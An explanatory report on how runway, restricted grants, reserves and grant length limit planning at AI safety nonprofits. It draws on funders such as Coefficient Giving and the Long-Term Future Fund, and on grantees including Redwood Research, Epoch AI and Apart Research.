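# Runway, Reserves and Grant Duration: What Limits Planning at AI Safety Nonprofits

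## Runway, reserves and restricted money

AI safety nonprofits are charities that try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical research. Redwood Research, for example, works on AI control, the problem of using an AI system safely even if it is trying to get around its overseers. Others gather data on AI progress, train people for the field or work on policy. Most sell little, so they rely on grants to pay salaries. They can make commitments only as far ahead as they expect to be able to pay for them, and this period is called their planning horizon.

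AI safety funding comes from a handful of funders, and mostly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that hosts public grant proposals, estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025, about 72 percent of the roughly $566 million given by all the funders in its table. These figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because the listed funders also give to each other. Coefficient's share should fall in 2026, when its expected $1 billion would be a little over half of the total.

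A single grantee can depend on one funder far more than that. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI, lists donations of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. Coefficient supplied about $48 million of the roughly $50 million for which the page gives amounts. Epoch also earns money from contracts with companies and governments, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower.

### Counting the months

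The usual measure of how long the money will last is runway, the number of months an organization can keep paying its costs if no new money arrives:

*runway in months = available cash ÷ monthly burn*

Burn, or burn rate, is an organization's monthly spending minus any steady earnings, such as fees for contract work. Future grants don't count, since burn is used to work out how long the organization would last without them. *2025 National State of the Nonprofit Sector Survey Findings* (Miller, Talansky and Deshmukh, 2025) uses a similar measure of how long an organization would last, called "months of cash", and reports that 52 percent of the US nonprofits surveyed had three months or less.

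Runway is cash divided by monthly costs, or burn, and the difficulty is in choosing the right figure for each. Philanthropy New York's *Understanding Financial Health Using the IRS Form 990*, a worksheet for reading the return that most US charities file each year, calculates burn by dividing total annual expenses by twelve. An outsider can do this for any charity that files the full form, but the result reflects past spending. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, grew from 6 staff to 20 in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 over the following year, according to Manifund. Dividing BlueDot's cash by last year's average monthly costs would greatly overstate its runway. A growing organization needs to use the monthly costs in its budget for the coming months, including the hires it has already promised to make.

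"Available" causes more trouble, because cash in the bank may not be available for the bill that happens to be due.

### What the cash may pay for

A grantee may spend a restricted grant only on a stated project or purpose, or within a stated period. According to PwC's accounting guidance, a donor's instructions on how and when to use a gift legally restrict the recipient. General operating support, also called unrestricted or core support, can fund any part of the organization's mission, which is much of its appeal to grantees.

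Epoch AI appears to have both restricted and unrestricted money. Coefficient gave it $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. Earlier that year, Coefficient gave it $2.7 million labelled for a public tracker of data centers and $600,000 labelled for computing. If those labels are binding, Epoch can't spend the tracker money on an unrelated research project unless Coefficient agrees.

Funders sometimes agree to lift a restriction. *Get revenue recognition right at not-for-profits* (Journal of Accountancy, 2017) describes a public library that finished a technology project with grant money left over and didn't know whether to return it. An accountant advised the library to call the foundation, which let it use the remainder for whatever it needed. A nonprofit about to miss payroll can also ask, but it can't count on the funder agreeing, and it can't spend the money on payroll until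 the funder does.

Designated funds, which are easily confused with restricted ones, are unrestricted money that the board has earmarked for a purpose and can release by a vote. Polanco (2012), in *The Key to Long Term Financial Health*, describes a board dividing its unrestricted money into a part that managers may use as needed, a rainy-day fund and a sum for a particular goal such as replacing equipment. She advises keeping the parts distinct so that the same dollars aren't promised to several uses. All of this money counts toward runway in an emergency, but a director should ask beforehand whether the board would really give up the new equipment.

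An operating reserve is unrestricted, readily available money that an organization keeps for shortfalls or opportunities and has not assigned to current spending. Larkin writes in *Nonprofits and Squirrels* that a reserve "keeps the doors open during a temporary financial drought", which may start when an expected grant does not arrive. Larkin also sees reserves as a way to pay for a change of direction, when a long-standing program is no longer the best use of people's time and closing it will cost money.

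Larkin describes working capital as the part that covers ordinary fluctuations, since payroll is due every payday but contributions come in spurts. In AI safety, those contributions can be very far apart. On Epoch's list, Coefficient's last two large general grants are dated April 2025 and October 2026, eighteen months apart, with money for the tracker and computing in between.

Polanco points out that many nonprofits put money from all their funders into a single bank account. The balance alone may therefore not show how much of the money is restricted to particular projects.

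### Liquid unrestricted net assets

Polanco's remedy is to start from the balance sheet, the statement of what an organization owns and owes on a given day. Net assets are what it owns minus what it owes. Liquid unrestricted net assets, or LUNA, are the part of this that is free of donors' restrictions and not tied up in buildings or equipment:

*LUNA = unrestricted net assets − (fixed assets − debt on those fixed assets)*

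*months of LUNA = LUNA ÷ average monthly expenses*

A City of San Diego tutorial uses the same formula with the terms in a different order. The formula subtracts fixed assets because a nonprofit can't pay salaries with a building. It adds back the debt because the mortgage has already reduced net assets, so subtracting the building's full value would count that amount twice. An office worth $1.0 million with a $0.7 million mortgage ties up only $0.3 million of the organization's own money. For a nonprofit that rents its office and computing power, fixed assets minus the debt on them is almost zero, so the result is close to its unrestricted net assets.

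Months of LUNA and months of cash can differ widely. *Less Is More* (Polanco and Snow, 2018) includes a sample dashboard for an organization with 5.6 months of LUNA and only 2.3 months of cash. LUNA can be the larger figure because it includes liquid investments and receivables (money owed to the organization). A research group with several project grants in the bank would probably have plenty of cash and little LUNA. A reader who has only one of the two figures can badly overestimate or underestimate the other.

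US nonprofits must also disclose, in the notes to their audited accounts, the financial assets they have available for general spending in the coming year. PwC explains that this figure excludes fixed assets, prepaid expenses and anything that won't turn into cash within the year. It is probably the best single number for an outsider to look up, but it doesn't show when during the year the money will arrive, so an organization with enough for the full year could still run out in March.

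### Why a healthy grantee can report a deficit

Multi-year grants, which cover at least two years, add a timing problem. Under US accounting rules, the recipient of an unconditional multi-year grant generally records all of it as income in the year of the award, regardless of when the cash arrives. *Conditional Versus Unconditional Multi-Year Grants* (Sullivan, Reale and Koenecke, 2026) gives the example of a $500,000 grant over five years, which the foundation records as a first-year expense in full, apart from a discount on the later payments. If the recipient spends $100,000 of such a grant each year, the grant adds a $400,000 surplus to its first year's result and a $100,000 deficit to each of the next four, even when spending goes to plan.

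Boards find this alarming. *How Can I Explain the Bottom-Line Budget Impact of Multi-Year Grants?* (Nonprofit Accounting Basics, 2021) answers an executive director in this position. A three-year grant can affect five budgets, because approval may come in one fiscal year and spending may start halfway through the next and continue into the fifth. The article recommends scheduling when the organization will use the money and adding two lines to the budget, one for income booked earlier for use this year and one for income booked this year for later use. Accounting rules don't allow those lines in the official statements, so the board should see the budget both with and without them.

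Audited statements reduce the distortion by reporting money with and without donor restrictions separately. Even general support usually counts as time-restricted if it is meant for a future year, and it becomes unrestricted when that year begins. Polanco and Snow therefore measure an operating surplus or deficit by the change in unrestricted net assets. For the same reason, LUNA can exclude next year's general support even if the grant agreement has been signed.

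The revenue total on Form 990 has no such smoothing. These are the figures for Redwood Research, in millions of dollars, from the filings on ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* page:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| 2022 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 10.9 |
| 2023 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

At the end of 2024, Redwood's net assets equaled about 27 months of spending at that year's rate, so its 2024 revenue of only $22,060 didn't mean it had collapsed. Some of those assets may have been restricted or hard to sell, though. The filings give no reason for the drop in income, but Redwood may have been living on earlier grants. Open Philanthropy had recommended $10.7 million over 18 months for general support and later added $5.3 million.

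The same thing may soon happen on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a recommendation of more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. If that grant is unconditional, one year's accounts will show a very large surplus and the next year's may show a large deficit.

According to KPMG's *FASB clarifies how NFPs and others account for grants*, a grant is conditional if the agreement contains both a barrier that the recipient has to overcome and a right for the funder to take the money back or stop paying. The recipient books income from a conditional grant only as it meets the conditions. Sullivan and colleagues give the example of an education grant that continues only if the recipient enrolls 200 students a year. Paying in instalments does not make a grant conditional, and neither does requiring reports.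 If a funder pays before the recipient has met the condition, the recipient may have to return the money, which makes it unreliable as runway.

A director can't tell from any of this how likely the money is to come. The old accounting rules involved a similar estimate, since a recipient could book a conditional promise at once if the chance of failing the condition was remote. Journal of Accountancy quotes the accountant Brian Zygmunt on an imaginary multi-year grant for general operations that the foundation could stop if it was not satisfied with progress. Zygmunt thought the recipient could reasonably book the grant, partly because the foundation had supported it for many years, but he expected other accountants to disagree. The rules changed in 2018, and *Improved Guidance for Not-for-Profit Grant and Contribution Accounting* notes that the estimate of likelihood is no longer part of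 the test. A director still needs that estimate for planning, but now has to make it without help from the accounts.

Public announcements mix these kinds of money. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported more than $30 million in funding commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A commitment can be cash already in the bank, a signed promise to pay next spring or an instalment that depends on results. An informal statement that a funder intends to give again is weaker than any of these, and a nonprofit should not record it in its accounts.

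### A worked example

Suppose an organization spends $200,000 a month and has $2.0 million in the bank. Its headline runway is ten months. But $1.1 million is restricted to one project, which costs $50,000 a month and is therefore funded for 22 months. Everything else, including the other researchers' salaries and the rent, costs $150,000 a month and has to come out of the remaining $0.9 million, which lasts six months.

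Usable runway counts only the money an organization may lawfully spend on the costs in question. This organization has six months of usable runway for core costs. After six months, it still has $0.8 million in the bank but can't use it to pay its core staff.

Neither standard formula gives this answer. Months of cash gives ten months, and months of LUNA gives 4.5. With no fixed assets to subtract, the LUNA formula divides the free $0.9 million by all monthly costs, including the $50,000 that the project grant already covers.

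Some restricted grants allow a contribution to overhead, but this may add little to the runway. Miller and colleagues report, in discussing government funding, that 70 percent of their survey respondents could charge only 10 percent or less for indirect costs such as rent and human resources. At 10 percent, the invented project would contribute $5,000 a month, and the usable runway would rise from 6 months to 6.2.

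A signed unrestricted grant that pays at the end of month 8 would arrive too late to cover payroll and other core costs in months 7 and 8, which total $300,000. The organization has no other money for those costs, even though it may already have booked the grant as income.

| End of month | Free for core costs ($ million) | Restricted to the project ($ million) | In the bank ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
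| 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8, before the new grant pays | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The last row shows what happens if the organization keeps paying everyone. The account never reaches zero, so the bank has no reason to refuse a payment, but the organization has spent $300,000 of the project's money in breach of the terms it accepted. A director who watches only the balance could do this without noticing.

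Closing down costs money too. Staff need notice, rent is due until the lease ends, and somebody has to hand over the work and file the final accounts. If this takes two months of core costs, it adds another $300,000. An organization that wants to close properly has to reserve that sum, which leaves $0.6 million of free money, enough for four months.

So by the end of month 4 the director needs a firm way to cover the gap or has to start closing, with $1.2 million in the bank and a signed grant four months away. Few boards would close in that position. Larkin suggests having a Plan B ready, which might be a bank line of credit, a local foundation that would help in an emergency or a plan to cut expenses to the minimum. The new funder might also agree to pay early. But each of these takes time to arrange, and after month 4 the organization is risking its staff's notice pay if none of them works.

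The dates would change with different numbers, but three things set the planning horizon in every case. The first is the amount of usable money, which here was less than half the bank balance. The second is the length and reliability of the grants. Short grants make gaps like this one more frequent, and every grant carries renewal risk, the chance that the funder renews late, for less, or not at all. The third is how funders react to saving. The invented organization could have avoided its crisis by saving another $300,000 of unrestricted money in earlier years, but if its funders had responded to the larger balance by cutting their next grants by the same amount, it would have ended up with the same six months.

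## Annual and multi-year grants

An organization with a 12-month grant has to apply for its next grant while the current one is still running, because a new grant takes months to arrange. The application has to rely on whatever results the organization has by then.

### From application to reapplication

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how the field's largest funder makes grants. An investigator, the staff member responsible for the grant, talks to the applicant and usually writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months examining the plans, the budget and the likely obstacles, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. Senior staff then decide, often within two weeks, and a partner such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation does the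 legal checks and sends the money. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits and 40 days for those elsewhere.

For a US nonprofit, this adds up to roughly two to four months for an ordinary grant and five to seven for a multi-year one. The final weeks carry little risk, since Coefficient Giving has paid over 99.5 percent of the grants it conditionally approved. Coefficient has also become faster. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient recently approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That speed is probably unusual, since funders tend to publicize their fastest grants and this applicant had a Fields Medal.

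The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly directs the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, works in annual rounds. Applications for its main 2026 round closed on April 22. The fund expected to announce recommendations in September and to have the money paid out by the end of the year, roughly five to eight months after the deadline. Anyone who missed the deadline had to wait for the next round, although the fund also makes faster "speculation grants" all year.

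The total wait, from applying to having the money, is the lead time. It determines how much work a grantee can point to when it asks for renewal:

*months of results at reapplication = length of grant − lead time*

If a grantee must apply for renewal six months before its grant ends, it will have six months of results to show from a 12-month grant and 30 months from a 36-month grant. Tripling the grant's length therefore makes the record five times as long. Even if the three-year grant requires a longer investigation, and the lead time rises to seven months, the grantee still has 29 months of results.

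A renewal may rest on less than six months of results. If the grant pays for a new researcher and finding one takes three months, the renewal rests on three months of that person's work. One commenter on *Should we fund people for more years at a time?*, a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey, wrote that a grantee on a one-year grant has to plan their work to have something to show after about six months.

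Average waiting times are a poor guide for a director who has to meet payroll. In the same discussion, someone from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to AI safety projects, said its median response time was about four weeks, with a long tail of very slow responses. Another commenter had asked a different fund, Lightspeed Grants, for a quick decision and got an answer within a week, but still hadn't received the money two months later. That commenter thought reliability mattered more than speed, which seems right for planning. A grantee can apply early enough for a decision that always takes five months, but if the decision could take either one month or seven, the grantee has to allow for seven.

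A late renewal may not cover expenses from the gap between grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, each award has an official start date, and expenses from before that date don't count toward the award. Grantees can request a particular start date while Coefficient is still processing the grant. A grantee that doesn't ask could receive its full renewal and still have two months of salaries that the new money can't cover.

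### The chance of an unbroken run

Suppose that each annual renewal has an 80 percent chance of success. Once an organization has its first grant, three unbroken years require two renewals, and the chance of getting both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. With *p* as the chance of each renewal,

*chance of n unbroken years = p^(n − 1)*

| Chance of each renewal | Three unbroken years | Five unbroken years |
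|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% |

A nonprofit with a three-year grant needs no renewal for the first three years, provided the funder pays. Covering six years takes one renewal, compared with five for annual grants. If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of six years of unbroken funding is 80 percent with three-year grants and 33 percent with annual ones. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of longer grants slightly, because a funder may be more selective when deciding on three years of money than on one, and a refusal then ends a bigger program.

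The formula also assumes that each renewal is independent of the last. If a funder instead always renewed the same four-fifths of its grantees and never renewed the rest, a grantee would still have an 80 percent chance of a first renewal, but everyone who got it would also get the second. The chance of three unbroken years would then be 80 percent rather than 64. Real funders fall somewhere between these cases. Coefficient's investigators follow a grant for years and commonly check in every six months, so one good renewal is evidence about the next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its evaluators every round, asks past grantees to apply again from scratch and warns them that earlier funding doesn't guarantee more, so its renewals are closer to independent. Its decisions are also harder to learn from, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) gives feedback only to applicants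 it recommends.

Having several funders makes an organization less likely to lose all its income but more likely to lose some of it. With one funder and an 80 percent chance of renewal, an organization has a 20 percent chance each year of losing everything. With three equal funders who decide independently, that chance falls to 0.8 percent, but the chance of losing at least a third of its income rises to 49 percent. The organization also has to write three sets of applications. AI safety funders aren't fully independent, though. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, supplied about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so an organization that relied on both had less protection than two independent funders would have given it.

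### What AI safety funders offer

First grants tend to be short. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving said it preferred to start with one to two years of funding and renew, perhaps at a larger scale, after some evidence of success. In a separate call, for AI that improves forecasting and reasoning, it expected projects to last six months to two years. Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered one to three years of funding in its 2026 call for technical research on trustworthy AI.

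Established organizations have received longer grants. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the text of a three-year grant from September 2025, and Coefficient's announcement gives the grant terms for Redwood Research and Epoch AI.

| Grant or program | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, first grants for AI governance | $200,000 to $2 million a year | Usually 1–2 years |
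| Coefficient, AI for forecasting and reasoning | $100,000 to $1 million | 6 months to 2 years |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | 1–3 years |
| Coefficient to FAR.AI | $28.7 million | 3 years |
| Coefficient to Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years |
| Coefficient to Redwood Research | More than $70 million | 2 years |

The shortest grants go to the organizations with the fewest results, which are also the ones that most need time to produce them. Coefficient has a good reason for this, since it learns most from the first year or two of a new project. It softens the effect with occasional "top-up" grants, which let a project that is clearly going well expand before its first grant ends.

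Funders in the field have made three-year grants before, and not only for the largest budgets. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* grant provided $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach, and a separate grant provided $1.7 million over three years for FAR.AI's coworking office. An office suits longer funding because leases often run for years.

A grant's stated length doesn't determine when the money arrives. The $22.7 million that Epoch received in October 2026 is almost exactly a third of its $68 million grant, so it looks like the first of three annual payments. If so, Epoch has a three-year plan but has received only one year of the money, so its cash runway is far shorter than the announcement suggests.

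Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes large multi-year awards as a series of one-year gifts or grants. The funder expects to continue the payments but doesn't guarantee them, and each depends on progress toward the goals in the proposal. If the second and third payments each had a 90 percent chance, the grantee would have an 81 percent chance of receiving all three years of funding, the same as with annual renewals at 90 percent. The grantee doesn't have to make a new case from scratch each year, and it knows roughly what the funder will judge, but it shouldn't count the second and third years as cash.

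Schmidt will consider making an exception and paying for a postdoctoral post up front if the university must secure several years of funding before it can hire, as French law can require. Applicants who merely find annual gifts inconvenient have a weaker case for an exception.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules set no standard grant length. The fund estimated that all its rounds together would distribute $20 million to $40 million. Some of its support comes as matching pledges, under which it adds, for example, two dollars for every dollar other donors give, up to a limit. A pledge may help with fundraising, but the recipient can't count on the money until other donors have given.

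Governments also fund the field through joint programs. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists one on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is among the funders, and the program offers up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier.

### The case for longer grants

Carey wrote his post after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, which ended a large source of funding. He wanted funders to give people and organizations with good records two to five years of funding at a time. The largest organizations seemed to get Open Philanthropy money only every two to four years, and even highly capable individuals normally got about 12 months of funding. He argued that longer grants would save time for both sides and let grantees plan further ahead, but he stressed job security most.

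A three-year grant saves little time for an organization with one main funder. At 20 hours per investigation, three annual grants take 60 hours and one three-year grant takes 20 or somewhat more, so the longer grant saves about one working week over three years. The saving is much larger for an organization with six funders, and for an individual, who does no research during a week of applications. For most organizations, though, the extra 24 months of results are a better argument for a three-year grant than the time saved.

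Carey pointed out to funders who worry about wasting money that some grantees have never been refused and would probably return money they didn't need. Applying every year takes these grantees time and rarely changes the outcome. But a grantee with a 99 percent chance of renewal each year already has a 98 percent chance of three unbroken years of funding, so a longer grant gives it little extra protection. A longer grant would most protect grantees whose renewal is doubtful, but with those grantees a funder has the most reason to avoid a multi-year commitment.

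However, a grantee that is almost certain to be funded may not know it. If it thinks its chance is 80 percent, it will plan on that basis. One commenter misunderstood the funding situation, applied late, was rejected and had to stop safety research for a time. The commenter said that an informed probability of future funding would help a lot. An organizer of Lightspeed Grants offered to give applicants such estimates, which were above 95 percent for some. This would take a funder very little effort, and it is odd that it isn't more common.

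The main objection in the discussion was that multi-year grants can shut out newcomers. A funder that commits all of its $300,000 to one experienced person for three years can't back a better newcomer in the second or third year. Another commenter replied that short grants lose good people too, because some who need more security never apply. Both are right about a fund that is short of money, so it matters whether money is the main constraint.

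The larger funders appear to be short of staff time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. During two and a half years at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or sit in the queue because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient names staff time as the main limit on its impact. Annual renewals therefore take staff time away from new applicants, the group they were supposed to help. A funder in this position should probably give proven grantees longer grants and spend the time saved on new applications.

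The newcomer objection still applies to smaller funds, which also can't count on future donations. According to one commenter, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund mostly raised money to give away within the next year, and their donors complained if they held it for longer. Donors also change their minds about which causes to support. If a fund in this position promised a three-year grant, it would be promising money that it doesn't have and that its donors haven't agreed to give. The Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Building Grants program briefly allowed two-year renewals, then dropped them because its own funding was uncertain.

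Another argument in the discussion was that annual renewals favor projects whose value is easy to explain. If a funder wants projects in the top 10 percent for both impact and ease of explanation, and the two are unrelated, only 1 percent of projects qualify. The commenter who made this calculation suggested giving motivated people a multi-year basic income, so that they could choose projects without worrying about how easy they are to explain. The argument depends heavily on the two traits being unrelated, because the funder loses much less if people with good projects also tend to explain them well. A funder that stops selecting for ease of explanation also still needs some way to choose whom to support.

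### Paying for several years at once

Suppose an agency has $400 million a year, and each of its grants costs $1 million a year for four years. If it pays annually, it can support 400 grants at a time and start 100 new ones each year. If it then switches to paying every new grant in full at the start, it still owes $300 million on older grants in the first year. That leaves only $100 million, which pays for 25 new grants at $4 million each.

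| Year after the change | Owed on older grants ($ million) | Left for new grants ($ million) | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 75 |
| 4 | 0 | 400 | 100 |

By the fourth year the agency is back to 100 new grants a year, but over the first three years it has made 150 fewer than it otherwise would have. Applicants considered in those three years were less likely to be funded. Those who did receive grants are much safer, because a later budget cut can't affect money they already hold.

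In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, went partway in this direction. It began paying a larger share of its new multi-year grants up front, which left money for fewer new awards. The mechanism is the same as in the invented agency, but the fall was smaller because the NIH didn't convert every grant.

A growing funder can avoid the problem. If the hypothetical agency's budget rose by 75 percent, to $700 million, it could pay the $300 million it owed and still start 100 grants with all four years paid upfront. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety have been growing faster than that, so it could pay more of its multi-year grants in advance without turning newcomers away, though it would have less freedom to change its mind. A small fund with a flat income would have to turn some newcomers away to do the same.

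### Arrangements between one year and three

Grantees and funders have suggested several compromises, and they deal with different problems.

A bridge loan covers salaries until an approved grant arrives, and the grantee then repays it. One commenter under Carey's post wanted a formal system for this, perhaps with fees paid by slow grantmakers. A loan would suit an organization with a conditional approval from Coefficient, since payment is almost certain. Borrowing without approval is dangerous, because a refusal leaves the organization with a debt and no grant. A borrower also needs to check the grant's start date, because the grant may not cover costs from before then.

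When the problem is refusal, a notice period is more useful. One commenter proposed longer grants that either side could end by giving notice. With a three-year grant and six months' notice, the organization has at least six months of secure money ahead until the grant's last six months. An annual grantee might hear about its renewal a month before the money runs out, which would be too late to close properly in the earlier example, where closing down took two months.

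Notice periods also partly solve the small fund's problem. A fund that promises six months' notice needs to hold only six months of each grantee's costs, not three years' worth, though it would have to persuade its donors that this money isn't idle.

Tapering payments work in a similar way. A commenter suggested that a funder giving $1 million for one year should automatically give $200,000 for the next. At the old rate of spending, $200,000 lasts 2.4 months, just enough for an orderly closure in the same example. A smaller team could keep going for longer. If the funder renews, it can count the $200,000 toward the new grant, so it spends nothing extra.

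Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* gives two years as the standard grant length. The farm animal welfare team aims to start a renewal investigation at least three months before a grant ends. If it declines to renew, it often provides a one-year exit grant at the same annual level, so many two-year grants may in practice be closer to three years. But the exit grant is at the team's discretion, so a cautious director can't budget for it, and three guaranteed months of funding might be more useful for planning than a probable year.

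Rolling grants are meant to reduce the work of reapplying. Under one proposal, a grant would continue from month to month by default, and the grantee would send updates instead of writing a large annual application. This works better the less often funders stop grants. For a rolling grant to have the same 80 percent chance of lasting another year as an annual renewal, it needs about a 98.2 percent chance of continuing each month. A funder that treated each month as a real decision could easily fall below that rate. Without a notice period, the grantee would never have more than a month of secure money.

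Paying a grant in tranches tied to milestones protects the funder. Hazell lists making the second half of a grant conditional on milestones among a grantmaker's ordinary tools, along with lengthening or shortening the grant. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which awards about $5 million a year, may pay for longer or larger projects in tranches, with the later ones contingent on progress. For the grantee, a lot depends on who decides whether it has met the condition. "Publish the dataset by June" is much easier to plan around than "satisfactory progress". But a research team with a fixed milestone can lose funding for dropping an idea that turned out to be wrong.

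Some commenters thought a good working relationship with a funder could replace a multi-year grant. If a grantee knows what it has to achieve and trusts the person judging it, a one-year grant can feel like a longer one. Another commenter replied that since FTX's collapse, few Open Philanthropy grantees had known what would get them more money or when they would hear about a decision. The relationship also depends on particular people, who may leave.

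### When the funder's own money runs out

The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of FTX, was a new and very large funder of AI safety work in 2022. When the exchange collapsed that November, the fund's leaders resigned, and Decrypt's *FTX Foundation Shutters Effective Altruism Fund as Key Execs Resign* reported that the fund was set to wind down. The departing team warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had already committed. Grantees could then rely only on money they had already received to meet their next payroll, whether they had been promised one year of funding or three.

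The Long-Term Future Fund got into difficulty more slowly. In July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month, which left it roughly one month of runway. It put on hold about 40 percent of the grants that met its standard. A stronger application might not have helped those applicants much.

Apart Research ran into the same fund's limits two years later. Apart runs short AI safety research hackathons that are open to anyone and helps the best participants develop their results into papers. In June 2025, it asked the public for $954,800 through Manifund. This would pay for about 12 months: $691,200 for eight full-time staff, $156,000 for program costs such as software and conference travel, and $107,600 for indirect costs and its fiscal sponsor, the charity that hosts it legally. The appeal had about three weeks to run and had raised $346 at an early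 count. Apart warned that it would have to disband the team if it didn't raise enough money.

Apart says it was highly confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had outperformed its previous one. Its application was the second-highest rated of those its investigator handled, but the fund turned it down because the request was large and the fund was short of money. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped, and slow replies from funders left little time to find an alternative.

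Apart had plenty of restricted grants for particular research projects, but few funders would pay for the organization as a whole or for its work bringing people into the field. Its usable runway was therefore much shorter than might be expected from its list of funders.

Apart acknowledged its own part in this. It had based its growth plans on the 2022 to 2024 funding trend, which didn't continue in 2025, and later thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. It also concluded that it should follow the finances of the foundations it relied on and treat past results as weaker evidence of future grants. This last lesson makes the renewal formula harder to apply. Apart may have estimated its own performance accurately, but *p* also depended on how much money the fund had.

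The appeal did much better after its slow start. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses AI to check its entries, lists a final total of $619,921 at the campaign's close on July 13. That would last a little under eight months at the planned rate of spending. Apart Research reordered its projects and reorganized its staff around the time of the fundraiser. In late 2025 it was still operating and looking for money again. With eight months of money and a six-month lead time, it had to start applying again about two months after the campaign ended.

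The Long-Term Future Fund announced on August 11, 2026 that it was closing (*Transformative AI Fund*, EA Forum, 2026). In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, explained that the managers wanted to do other work and that legally unusual grants caused too much friction with the charity that housed the fund. A lack of money wasn't the reason this time, as about $3.7 million remained. The managers planned to distribute three-quarters of it to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding platform, and give the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

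The managers tried to protect applicants who were waiting for an answer by promising to reply to all live applications and by passing applications to Lightcone Commons when the applicant had agreed to share them. Applicants who had refused permission, perhaps for good privacy reasons, had fewer chances of funding.

The successor can't replace the old fund for everyone. EA Funds, which runs it, expects grants to be typically below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. The new fund started with about $1 million, and a request the size of Apart's would take nearly all of that. The new team also has to form its own view of each applicant. Parikh said one reason for retiring the old name was that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and the new team hadn't yet earned the same reputation. Giving What We Can came to a similar conclusion for donors in *Our plans for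 the Risks and Resilience Fund*, where it declined to rely on its evaluation of the old fund when judging the new one. Grantees who had spent years building trust with the old managers will likewise have to make their case again to people who don't know them.

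## General support and the trust-based philanthropy debate

The organization in the worked example had $0.8 million in the bank but no money it could use to pay its core staff, because a funder had restricted a large grant to one project. Supporters of trust-based philanthropy think funders restrict grants far too often. They ask funders to give general support for several years and require little reporting. They claim that grantees funded this way plan better, keep better staff and achieve more. The evidence on planning is fairly good, but the evidence on achievement is limited, mostly because hardly anyone has measured it.

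### What a restriction does for each side

A funder that restricts a grant gets some control over the grantee's work. A foundation can pay a think tank to study how to test AI models for dangerous abilities without also paying for its work on trade policy. The funder can also attribute results more easily. If the grant paid for a dataset, the funder can inspect it, find out who uses it and tell its board what the money bought. After a general grant, the funder has to judge the whole organization, and it may have supplied only a tenth of the budget.

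Restrictions may also prevent waste. Donors rarely see exactly what a charity does with their money, and an old argument in economics is that restrictions stop managers from spending it on themselves. Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, contrasts this with the newer view that restrictions keep nonprofits from spending money where it would do the most good.

Restricting a grant gives a funder less control than it seems to. Suppose a think tank has $1 million of unrestricted money and plans to spend $400,000 of it on AI testing. A foundation then gives it $400,000 restricted to AI testing. The think tank can spend the grant as promised and move its own $400,000 to trade policy, so in effect the foundation has paid for trade policy. A restriction changes what an organization does only if the grant is larger than the amount it would have spent on the project anyway. Restrictions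 therefore constrain organizations with little unrestricted money the most.

Those organizations also have the most trouble with overhead. *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020) draws on surveys of 168 foundation chief executives, 105 program officers (the staff who handle grants) and 212 nonprofit leaders, conducted for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US nonprofit that studies and advises foundations. Among foundations that make project grants, 56 percent sometimes or always cap the share that can go to overhead, and the median cap is 15 percent.

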